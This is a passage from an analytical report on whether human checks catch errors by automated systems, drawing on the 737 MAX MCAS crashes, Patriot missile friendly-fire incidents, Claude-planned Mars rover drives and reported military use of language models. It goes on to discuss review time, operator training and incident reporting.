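The participants were members of the public with no military training, so the results may not carry over to officers. Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign participants' levels of experience with AI. The people who knew most about AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, so a course on AI might not have the same effect as that experience.

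Even so, the result is a reason for caution about short introductions to AI tools, since a little knowledge may be worse than none. Henley describes DASH 3 operators who arrived sceptical and became more confident during the experiment. The Air Force could test whether that confidence was justified by inserting plans with known faults, such as using an infrared weapon under cloud, at different places in the ranked list. It could then compare how often new users and people with months of practice approve them.

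## What operational use and past accidents show

Accident investigators study people who had no warning that a machine was about to go wrong, whereas researchers choose the conditions of their experiments. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Neither system contained a language model, but in each case designers or commanders had relied on people to catch the machine's error.

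### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the original design. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

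The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. A single faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on an aircraft that was flying normally.

### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two grades below catastrophic. This classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column and immediately re-trim the aircraft, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure that includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

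Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the failure within one second and react within three more, according to an account of the Indonesian investigation by ThePrint, an Indian news site. Fortune (2020) reports that a US House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation in 2012, and had concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

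Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated tail as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause this in service, so the pilots got none of the other warnings it sets off. Boeing did not look at repeated activations either, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

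The classification also affected the design. If Boeing had chosen the catastrophic grade, the rule against single failures would have barred it from letting MCAS act on a single sensor. Boeing in effect relied on its assumption about how pilots would respond instead of on a second sensor.

### What the three crews faced

The failure first occurred on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking for the whole flight. The displays on the two sides showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

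The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how this crew recovered. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided his own were wrong. The first officer found the aircraft "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the observer seat told them they were diving. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. ThePrint reports that the crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS. When the captain later switched the motor back on, the nose went down again, so he switched it off and they flew on to Jakarta.

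A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS moved the tail more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the switches on the control wheel, but they only partly reversed the last few. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did set the cutout switches, but the tail was already out of position and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The flight recorder shows that the motor was working again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS moved the tail once more, and all 157 people on board died.

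Certification guidance had let Boeing assume that pilots would respond correctly. Of the three crews that faced the failure, one kept control, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. KNKT also examined the training and teamwork of the Lion Air crew that crashed, and better-prepared pilots might have saved that aircraft. The Ethiopian crew took the required step, but the tail had already moved too far for it to work. An assessment based only on whether pilots respond correctly would have counted this response as a success.

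### What the accident board recommended

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should repeat its assessments, accounting for every alert the underlying failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules.

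A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification still did not require them.

For a language model that names the wrong engine, the equivalent test would present the bad advice amid everything else that happens when an engine loses oil, such as vibration, other warnings and a call from air traffic control. A pilot who spots the error in a quiet simulator session may miss it under those conditions. To get certification credit for the pilot's check, a developer would need results from the harder test.

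Boeing has acknowledged that it was wrong about how quickly pilots would respond, according to KTVQ, a television station in Montana. It redesigned MCAS to act only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. It also limited the system's force so that pilots can always override it with the control column. Boeing revised manuals and training too, but most of the added protection comes from reducing what the software can do before anyone responds.

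### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US surface-to-air missile system that can shoot down both aircraft and ballistic missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry.

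Patriot's software classifies an object partly by how it flies. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, so the operators' screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The operators could check by sending a radio signal to the aircraft, whose transponder should reply with a code that identifies it as friendly. They sent the signal and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. A missile doesn't answer either, so the operators could not use this check to distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

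Other information might have helped the operators judge the system's classification of the object, but nearly everything they knew about the object came from that same system. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

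If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the inquiry found that they followed the rules of engagement.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Batteries therefore kept the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed.

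In early April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

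Commanders had added a human approval step, but the officer gave the order that served as approval without intending to approve anything. A similar error could happen in a cockpit or command post if one button both accepts a language model's plan and starts its first step. Designers can avoid it by separating the two commands and showing what each will do.

### Trust in Patriot

A single error rate gives a misleading picture of these incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties, but they were 18% of the 11 engagements by US batteries. When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft makes a large share of the alarms false.

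The board found the largely automatic procedure better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this environment. It also found that operators had been trained to trust the software. It recommended more human involvement and control. The identification equipment had performed badly in earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), which assesses how the Army dealt with human factors in the system, traces the overtrust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot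 officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly aircraft had atrophied.

Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He later argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

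The case for automation is also strong. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. No more missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested against one.

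The U.S. Army says it has since changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. Hawley confirms that operators now learn to question the system's classifications, but he wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training.

### What carries over to language models

People wrote the rules in MCAS and Patriot, so once investigators understood the accidents, engineers could find the rule responsible and change it, for example by making MCAS compare its two sensors. If a language model misreads an engine warning, there is no such rule to find. The error may also be harder for testers to reproduce than a sensor fault, because it may occur only in response to a particular wording.

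In another respect, the accidents may overstate the danger. MCAS physically moved the tail, so the crew could not simply ignore it, whereas a language model that only displays text has no effect on the aircraft if the crew ignores it. MCAS is therefore more comparable to a model that acts or prepares actions than to one that finds manual pages.

The lessons about human operators carry over best to language models. A crew facing several alarms has the same limited attention whether the bad information comes from a faulty sensor or from a model's wrong answer. Operators also can't watch for a weakness that nobody has told them about. If a developer's tests show that a model confuses two engine variants, the developer would have to include that in the training of the crews who will use it. The Army did not train Patriot crews on that system's known misclassifications.

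The MAX crashes are also an argument for using a language model. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action to take first when many alerts appear, and then for airliners to have such tools. The Lion Air crews faced a single fault that looked like several, and a model that connected the shaking column, the disagreeing airspeeds and the moving trim wheel might have led them to the cutout switches sooner.

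The manuals Boeing gave pilots before the first crash did not describe MCAS, so a model searching them would have found nothing about it. If the model had taken its data from the left side, it would also have started from a false angle-of-attack reading and might have advised the crew to lower the nose. To help, it would have needed both sensors' readings and an accurate account of how the aircraft worked. A simple comparison of those readings would also have caught the fault.

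### Claude's route for a Mars rover

The best-documented operational use of a language model to plan a vehicle's movements took place on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude received orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path as a series of waypoints, a task that human planners normally do.

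The engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. This confirmed that the commands would work with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation also predicted the rover's position and hazards along the route.

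The laboratory does not mention any corrections to the routes. The only account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result and says that the engineers needed to make only minor changes. In its one example, the engineers had images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. They improved the plan because, unlike the Patriot operators, they had information that the system they were checking lacked.

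The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. It steers itself around obstacles between waypoints, and *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows it choosing among several paths during the second drive. The safe arrivals therefore resulted from Claude's plan, the engineers' review and the rover's own navigation. Two successes in two drives are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%.

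A mistake could still have been very serious, since the Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never moved again. The demonstration was reasonably safe because engineers had time to review the plan. A signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer the rover directly, and engineers had to settle the whole plan beforehand. Neither organisation says how long the review took, but the rover stays parked until it receives a plan, so a review can take hours. Rejecting a plan loses only some driving time.

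| Case | Time to check | Information independent of the machine | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Seconds | The other pilot's instruments | The nose keeps going down |
| The Tornado | About one minute | Almost none | The Tornado lands, but a real missile would hit the battery |
| The Mars drives | Hours, if needed | Ground-level images | The rover stays parked |
| A prepared engine shutdown | Seconds to minutes | The warning and the gauge | The engine keeps running and may fail |

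According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. That saving is useful only if the review remains thorough. If planners come to rely on routes that are nearly always right and spend less time on the ground-level images, they will lose the check that found the sand ripples.

### Language models in military operations

Much less is public about the use of language models in war. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, Fox News reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that these tools help staff sift large amounts of data quickly, and that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name the models. The Pentagon's tests of new Claude models do not show how any particular headquarters uses them.

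The more specific accounts come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. After the first strikes on Iran, the Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. The Washington Post, also citing unnamed people, reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude, had proposed and ranked targets in that campaign. These sources may well have had direct knowledge, but outsiders can't check whether Claude chose targets from raw intelligence, ranked a list that analysts had prepared or summarised documents about the listed targets. The human reviewer would have a different amount of work in each case.

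Cooper's assurance that people decide could describe a careful review or a ten-second glance. Suppose a headquarters approves 1,000 targets in a day and has 20 qualified reviewers who each work 12 hours. If one person reviews each target, they have about 14 minutes for it. If two people do, they have about seven minutes each. That might be enough for a target that analysts have studied for years, but probably not for a building that a model picked out of that morning's reports. The Pentagon has not published the real numbers or the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject.

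Even the rejection rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the rejected targets were wrong. Testers could measure this in exercises by planting errors. After real strikes, investigators could compare the approved targets with what the strikes hit.

### Why incident records are nearly empty

No aviation accident report or regulator's safety notice appears to name a language model as a cause or contributing factor. This is weak evidence of safety, because few crews have flown with one. Nobody appears to publish the total flight hours with a language model assistant. If the total were 500 hours, an accident-free record would show only that the accident rate is below about 0.006 per hour, which is 600 times the target for a major failure condition.

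Reporting is also incomplete. Pilots in the United States can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and European rules make some reports mandatory. These systems work best when the crew knows that something went wrong and why. A pilot who notices that a chatbot gave a wrong speed may not report it, or may report it without mentioning the chatbot. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage, so it will miss errors that had no visible consequences.

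Pilots can leave out important details even when they report a frightening flight. The captain of the Lion Air crew that recovered reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but did not tell the engineer that the control column had shaken throughout the flight or that he had used the cutout switches. He filed a report through the airline's electronic system early the next morning. The safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30, some two hours after the aircraft had crashed with its next crew.

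Crew reports give a skewed picture of a model's errors because crews can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers, and crews catch 800 of them and report one in 20 of those. The authority receives 40 reports, all about errors that the human check stopped. The 200 errors that crews accepted are more dangerous, but crews can't report them unless something goes visibly wrong.

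Automatic recording would fill much of this gap. A cockpit or mission system could store each question, the passages retrieved, the answer, the versions of the model and documents, and what the crew did next. Investigators could reconstruct the MAX crashes because the flight recorders had captured both the automatic tail movements and the pilots' responses. Without a similar record, investigators might never learn that a crew who shut down the wrong engine had been following instructions on a tablet.
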